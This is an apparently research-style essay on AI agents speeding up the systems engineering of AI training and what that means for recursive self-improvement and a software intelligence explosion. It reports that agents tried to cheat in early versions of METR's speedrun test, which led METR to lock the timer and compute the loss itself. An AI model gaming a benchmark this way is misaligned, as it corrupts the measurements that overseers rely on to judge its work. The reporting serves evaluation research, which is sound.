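In July 2026, METR published a way to compare agents with people on problems that people have already worked on for a long time. Agents tend to make quick progress and then stall, while people improve more steadily, so an agent may achieve more with a small budget and a person more with a large one. METR calls the budget at which the two do equally well the agent's expenditure horizon.

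To measure it on the speedrun, METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. It interviewed two prolific contestants, who estimated that six of their records had taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

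METR then ran six models as agents, once each, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. The agents had 32 H100s to experiment on and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Afterwards, METR timed the solutions again, running each at least 40 times if its agent had claimed progress.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise and disappeared in the new timings. The other four models made real progress, with horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows the results for the best two and their horizons under other assumptions about the cost of human work.

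| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed speedup | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's main estimate is that $10,000 of human work would make training about 4% faster, compared with the 1.5% speedup Opus 4.8 achieved on a similar budget. The human figure excludes GPU time, but this makes little difference because the two contestants each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

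The agents were much less careful with GPUs, which accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more economical setup would cut the cost considerably without much change to the horizon or the final speedup, because the agents had largely run out of good ideas. One contestant said that the human competitors were also limited by ideas rather than compute.

The assumed cost of human work matters more. If each 1% costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is more than four times as high, and if it costs them $1,000, the horizon falls almost to zero. METR's estimate also leaves out the research that contestants borrowed from published papers, so the true human cost is probably higher.

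The agents also started from a program that included improvements by earlier agents, which may have left fewer improvements that agents can find easily. On the other hand, a developer could have trained its model on the speedrun, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they do this. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, proposes using speedruns as a training environment in which a model earns a reward for beating the last record.

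METR concluded that agents working alone had not yet had much effect on the contest. That conclusion applies to models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with stronger ones.

### What the agents changed

METR asked the contest's maintainer whether the agents' changes were good enough to accept. The table lists the most important changes. The speedups listed are the agents' own estimates for individual changes, so they add up to more than the confirmed totals.

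| Agent | Change | Estimated speedup | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Train for about 60 fewer steps, with a larger share of them on long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Let tokens attend to fewer earlier tokens in the last stage | 0.6% | Acceptable, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Keep training past the end of the schedule until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
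| GPT-5.5 | Use a running average of the output layer's weights for the final test | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating some layers when the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Prepare training data more efficiently on the CPU | 0.4% | Good |

The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but some of the largest gains came from the rejected ones. The acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5, for example, tried about 650 versions, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

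Only one of the three changes that the maintainer called good was systems engineering. GPT-5.5 noticed from the step times in its training logs that data loading was slowing the run, so it rewrote the loader. The maintainer called this small example of an agent finding a bottleneck for itself the "coolest one" of the batch. The other two changes affected how the model learns or which weights it uses at the end.

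The division also affects whether an improver needs to look inside a model. GPT-5.5 needed only timings to fix the data loader. One contestant METR interviewed usually looks for improvements by examining the validation data and the trained weights for anything odd, such as a weight that has gone to zero. That contestant spent about 20 hours studying the validation data and the behaviour of attention heads before finding a 0.7% gain. This work relies on the weights much more than systems engineering does, but it is still far from explaining everything they do.

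The agents also tried to cheat in early versions of METR's test. METR had to move the timer into a file the agents couldn't edit, make sure the model was untrained when the timer started, and calculate the loss itself. Agents have more ways to cheat on a whole training run than on a kernel, because they can interfere with the data and the stopping rule as well as the timer.

### People working with agents

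Most engineers use agents as assistants, so tests of agents working alone can underestimate their value. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people worked with agents. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training run.

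The participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast, though their scripts didn't necessarily run faster by the same factor. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one. It is still some of the most direct evidence on systems engineering, since the participants had to shorten the runtime of a complete training program.

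Prime Intellect, a company that rents out GPUs and develops open models, let Codex and Claude agents work on a NanoGPT speedrun for longer. In a run where they had to come up with new ideas, the agents could not improve on the baseline. The company then gave them those ideas along with their earlier work and let them continue. People had already beaten the agents' results before the last of these runs.

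Staff intervened around 100 times. Most of the time they were only checking what the agents were doing, a job the company later gave to another agent. They also stepped in when an agent broke the contest's rules, needed a restart or spent too long on one method, so people still had to decide when a line of work was no longer worthwhile.

### Layouts and number formats at full size

Almost no public tests have agents choose a parallel layout or a number format for a large training run. The speedrun can't test this because it runs on a single server. The Borg formula is the clearest case of an agent improving software for a large cluster, but it assigns separate jobs to machines rather than dividing one training job among them.

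An obvious reason for the gap is the amount of compute each test takes. Tao and colleagues' largest layout used 512 B300s, and testing a layout of that size for ten minutes takes about 85 GPU-hours. That is more than NVIDIA and Cursor used per kernel, on average, in their whole three-week optimization search.

Testing number formats takes even more compute. Agrusa and colleagues needed well over 150 billion tokens to rank 4-bit recipes reliably. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 2,200 GPU-hours on B200s at an MFU of 40%. An agent that tried 100 recipes this way would use 220,000 GPU-hours and might still pick one that fails later.

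Switching to BF16 gradients destabilized *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, but only after about 8 trillion tokens. An agent that made the same change would have measured a real speedup and a normal loss in any test short enough to be practical.

An agent could avoid many of these experiments by calculating each layout's memory use per GPU, traffic between GPUs and pipeline idle time. All three follow from fairly simple formulas, which would rule out most layouts. A simulator could narrow the choice further, as one did for Borg. The remaining candidates would still need a test on the real cluster, because simple formulas miss effects such as the slowdown that Tao and colleagues measured when communication and computation overlapped.

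Changes that work separately can also interfere with one another. *FastKernels* (2026) tests for this by timing agents' kernels one at a time and then in combination. In a full training run, a kernel that needs more memory could make it necessary to recompute activations, which could take more time than the kernel saves.

### Systems engineering inside AI companies

Companies have published some evidence that using agents speeds up their model training, but most of it concerns kernels. Meta uses a system of agents to write kernels for the recommendation models behind its advertising. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), the system cut development time from weeks to hours, and its kernels ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions in production uses that included training. The system also writes kernels for Meta's own chips. Because the underlying language models' training data doesn't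 cover these chips, the system gives the models documentation on the hardware.

The PyTorch baseline probably exaggerates the largest of these speedups, and the range doesn't measure how much faster a whole model trained. AlphaEvolve's 1% is more informative here because Google measured the effect on the whole model's training time.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as many lines of code with its Mythos Preview model, and that they estimated their own productivity gain at around fourfold. More code doesn't increase research output in proportion. Suppose researchers used to spend 30% of their time on coding, and output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its original share of the time. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 8^0.3, or about 1.9. The 30% is only an example, but in this model output would rise eightfold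 only if research consisted entirely of coding.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has tried to measure the effect on research output directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

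The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says that figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

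METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would put AI's contribution at a factor of roughly 1.7. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

These figures don't measure how much of the gain came from systems engineering. The index can rise because a faster kernel lets a company train on more data, but also because of better data or a better method of reinforcement learning. Ruling out faster growth in compute still leaves better use of existing chips and every kind of algorithmic progress as possible causes.

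Outsiders can't investigate further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of this material was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

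Anthropic's estimates show how much wording matters when a result is close to a threshold. The public version of its August risk report described a substantial speedup from AI, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

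### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly sped up the whole process. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organizational investment.

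The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view a month later. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The article uses the term broadly, for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Such help could be important to each new model without making progress faster, especially if each model is harder to build than the last. The October finding deserves more weight about speed because it rests on a measured trend.

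The 88% figure also covers all kinds of code, so it is a poor measure of how well agents do systems engineering. A person who sets a target for a kernel and approves the result has steered the change, even if an agent did all the optimization.

### Checkable work and judgment

METR's tests of public models help explain why agents have progressed further on kernels than on whole runs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and this length doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

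Agents do worse when success is hard to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Most systems engineering is closer to the first kind of task. A program can measure tokens per second, memory use and idle time without human judgment, and GPT-5.5 found its data-loading problem from such measurements. The exceptions are decisions whose consequences appear late, such as whether to trust a new number format for 20 trillion tokens. These can also be checked eventually, but an agent can't wait that long for every attempt, so it has to judge from short runs, as human engineers do.

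## How far automating this work could speed up AI progress

Coding agents can already do much of the systems engineering that a program can score. Hardware-aware gains are good evidence against the older argument that AI can't improve itself much until somebody understands how intelligence works, or until the AI understands its own weights. Another older argument for expecting limited progress is that making calculations faster soon runs into a ceiling. That ceiling does exist for any fixed set of chips, so a lot depends on how developers use the savings.

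### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI would reach human level by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he argued that developers would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all of these unlikely by 2045, partly because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the more complicated the next thing to understand turns out to be. Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that progress doesn't require understanding, since people can scan and simulate systems without it.

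*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 definition of a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding and self-modification. Such a system would read and rewrite its own program, but a language model's abilities lie in billions of weights that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blog post made up largely of a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, presents this as a reason to doubt strong self-improvement. Claude's replies also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems and conclude that a system can never fully see itself from outside.

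The theorems don't support a conclusion that strong. They show that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A program can still find a faster kernel, and a timer can confirm the speedup without any proof. An AI can also work on its successor, with the same access to its code and weights as any engineer. In its replies, Claude accepts that people already use AI tools to speed up AI development, but disputes improvement through self-knowledge.

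### What the gains show about understanding

Most systems engineering can be done without such self-knowledge. FlashAttention's inventors, for example, could measure its speed on random vectors. Systems engineering probably accounted for between a seventh and a quarter of the fall in the cost of training a GPT-2-level model.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine of them took a negligible number of FLOPs to develop. Barnett explains that many such innovations compute a mathematically identical result more efficiently, so testing them doesn't require training a large model.

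An AI system has reportedly also done this work for its own model family. In a November 2026 video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic said that its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD GPUs in three days with almost no human help. It said Claude ported or wrote nearly all the kernels, and that moving to a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers several months. Anthropic was selling shares at the time, and getting a model to run is easier than getting it to run fast. But if the account is accurate, an AI did a large engineering job on the software that runs it without interpreting the model's weights.

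This evidence is limited because engineers chose some low-precision recipes by looking at activation and gradient statistics. That work depended on the values inside a model, though not on what those values represented.

Making computation more efficient also does not improve how a model learns. Sanderson and colleagues point out that FlashAttention does not change the attention mechanism itself. To get a better model, the developer has to use the saved compute for more training or more experiments. Lambert describes infrastructure gains as "fixed improvements" in the rate and scale of experiments.

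Hardware-aware gains therefore show that an AI can contribute to its own improvement without understanding its weights. Allen's brake could still apply, because better learning methods could become harder to find. Economists who model AI research represent this problem as diminishing returns.

### Ceilings on utilization and precision

A training run at 40% MFU can become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips in the same number format, because utilization can't exceed 100%. The practical limit is closer to 2, since even good kernels fall short of the claimed peak. Formats with fewer bits raise the limit. The table starts from a BF16 run on B200s at 40% MFU.

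| Format | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 |
| FP8 | 5 |
| FP4 | 10 |
| 1 bit, if every halving of the bits doubled the peak | 40 |

The last row is hypothetical, because a B200's tensor cores get no faster below 4 bits. The figures in every row hold only if the whole run can use the format and the model learns as well as before, which is not true of current 4-bit recipes.

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that optimization can greatly improve efficiency once, but can't multiply it by 10 after two years, 100 after four and 1,000 after six, since utilization can't exceed 100% and formats can't go below 1 bit. Even the tenfold gain in the FP4 row is only about a year of software progress at Epoch AI's best guess of the current rate. Better agents help developers reach these limits sooner but don't change them.

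One reply is that every new chip reopens the gap between achieved and peak speed. FlashAttention-2 reached about a third of the H100's peak, and reaching three-quarters required a rewrite. *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2024) cites estimates that computing speed grows threefold every two years while memory bandwidth grows only 1.6-fold, which would keep creating work for kernel engineers. Some gains also require the new hardware. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention-3's FP8 speedups are unavailable on GPUs of the A100's generation or earlier.

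Byrnes compares this work to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Agents could at least reduce the number of months that new chips spend running code written for old ones.

That reply does not work if an intelligence explosion is defined with compute held fixed, because no new chips arrive to reopen the gap. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates this software-only case from explosions that also involve better or more numerous chips. Steady growth in hardware would speed up progress but would not by itself turn it into an explosion. *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms* points out that the product of two exponentials is still an exponential.

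Inference leaves more room for improvement on existing chips. A model writing a single answer processes one token at a time, so memory bandwidth limits a B200 to about 0.4% of its BF16 peak. Writing 32 answers at once raises this to about 11%.

A faster kernel can't overcome this limit. Engineers have to generate more answers at once or use methods such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because the model has to generate long answers, and as the shorter ones finish, fewer are left to share each reading of the weights. Companies with many users already batch their requests, so they have less to gain than the single-answer figure suggests.

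Developers can also redesign models to suit the chips. Byrnes gives the example of attention over long texts, where storing the keys and values for every head takes so much memory that chip utilization falls to almost nothing. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, let all heads share one set of keys and values. This made long texts practical but lowered quality, and later designs recovered most of the loss. Such changes can raise the limit on efficiency without new hardware, but developers have to train models to test them.

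Finally, agents can help design chips. AlphaEvolve has removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. Both could allow far more progress than software improvements alone, but only once the new chips have been manufactured, and neither loop operates when compute is fixed.

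### Tadepalli's two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model that can help judge how much a gain with an upper limit matters. The model treats AI research as a large set of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on them per unit of compute. The model assumes a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of physical compute. A software intelligence explosion occurs if AI progress keeps raising its own growth rate.

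Both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research capacity. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited compute would raise capacity to only 5.9 times what human researchers achieve alone, under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how well work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If tasks could not make up for one another at all, the limit would be 2 times, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

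For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The two rates are logarithmic and correspond to efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. If the ratio of the efficiency rate to the staff rate is above 1, each round of progress adds more than enough research capacity to offset the greater difficulty of the next. If the ratio is below 1, progress slows down.

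The capability return measures how fast the limit set by human-only tasks rises. Tadepalli bases it on METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days in the data used, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli also estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
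| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1 and an explosion followed. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of all simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development.

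The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, giving half the weight to the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on a set of science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate alone would give a return of 1.36, while another that counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on model size would give 0.10. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

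Efficiency here refers to inference compute, the compute that runs the AI researchers, so a faster inference kernel raises it directly. If the kernel lets the same chips generate 20% more tokens for the same tasks, the company has the equivalent of 20% more AI researchers. A faster training kernel doesn't count, because the model doesn't include training or experiment compute. The data only partly match this definition. Falling prices can reflect better inference kernels, but the other three estimates measure training FLOPs, which faster kernels don't reduce.

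### One 2.5-fold gain or one every year

A rise in utilization from 40% to 100% would multiply inference efficiency by 2.5. By coincidence, this is almost exactly one year of progress at Tadepalli's baseline rate, since the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92. The model writes efficiency as:

efficiency = c × A^η

Here A is the level of AI technology and η determines how strongly efficiency rises with it. A one-off gain multiplies c by 2.5 but doesn't change η. The efficiency return depends on η and on how quickly ideas get harder to find, but not on c, so a single gain can't raise the return from below 1 to above 1.

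It can still save a lot of time. If AI labour is the only bottleneck and extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work, research goes 2.5 times as fast at every later level of technology, so a path that would have taken five years takes two. Progress would still slow down along that path if the return is below 1, and an explosion would come sooner if it is above 1.

The gain is smaller when people are also a bottleneck. If AI can do half of the tasks and supplies as much work as the human researchers, making it 2.5 times as efficient raises total research capacity by a factor of about 1.5.

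If efficiency rises 2.5-fold every year, it is 98 times as high after five years, whereas a one-off 2.5-fold gain leaves it only 2.5 times as high.

The baseline efficiency return is so close to 1 that Tadepalli calculates a reduction of about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. If better use of existing chips supplies more than 6% of current efficiency growth, reaching the ceiling on those gains could bring the return below 1 unless other improvements replaced them. However, the uncertainty in the return is much larger than 6%, so the calculation shows how sensitive the result is rather than what will happen.

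### Reasons to expect a larger effect

Systems engineering can reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI labour. Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. A training kernel that doubles the speed of a small test run has the same effect.

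Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula for the rate of discovery. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the rate is proportional to the square root of their product. If AI does all the labour and inference becomes 2.5 times as fast, discovery speeds up by a factor of 1.58. If experiments also become 2.5 times as fast, the factor is 2.5.

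These gains can compound with other automated research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, starts from the study's estimate that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled. Model capabilities also depend on training compute, which grows at its own rate, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to account for the doubling. By the square-root formula, researchers' labour would have to speed up four to nine times, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

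Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. On this view, systems engineering can give other research more AI labour and more experiments early on, when a few months' lead may be valuable, and doesn't have to sustain the growth alone.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

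The main objection is that compute for experiments could still run short. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but scarce compute eventually holds back progress if it is below 1.

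Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labour can replace compute in AI research depends on whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training runs. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. When they counted only these large experiments, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means labour could not replace the experiments at all.

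Efficiency gains don't relieve a shortage of such large experiments. Suppose a company can afford ten a year. If all its kernels become twice as fast and it doubles the size of its largest training runs, it can still afford only ten.

Both estimates rest on 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate for large experiments badly wrong. Davidson adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed as it would have if those experiments were the bottleneck.

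Davidson still takes the compute objection seriously. If labour and compute were as hard to substitute in AI research as labour and capital are in US manufacturing, even unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about six times as fast. Davidson finds that limit implausibly low and expects one above 30. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. FP4's maximum tenfold gain would supply one of the five tenfold gains required.

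Some systems engineering needs many chips even when it needs few FLOPs. Barnett estimates that developing ZeRO took negligible computation but used hardware with a combined peak of 50,000 TFLOP/s, equivalent to 400 V100s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats human labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. Relieving one of them may therefore achieve little if another is already limiting research.

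Diminishing returns could also keep progress from accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of the return to AI research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields, all high enough for progress to accelerate if AI did all the research. But Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, which is too low for that.

Lambert expects AI progress to look closer to linear than exponential, even as AI takes over much of the engineering, because the research process itself limits how much agents can help. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, but few could find useful work for 30 or 40. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert's argument is weaker for kernels than for the rest of research, because a program can generate the tasks and score the results.

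The time each round of improvement takes sets another limit. Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become infinite in a finite time, as it does in some of these models, only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. Faster training kernels shorten each round, although they don't appear in Tadepalli's model. But a training run that takes three months at 40% MFU would still take about five weeks at 100%. To shorten it further on the same chips, developers would have to use fewer bits or fewer FLOPs.
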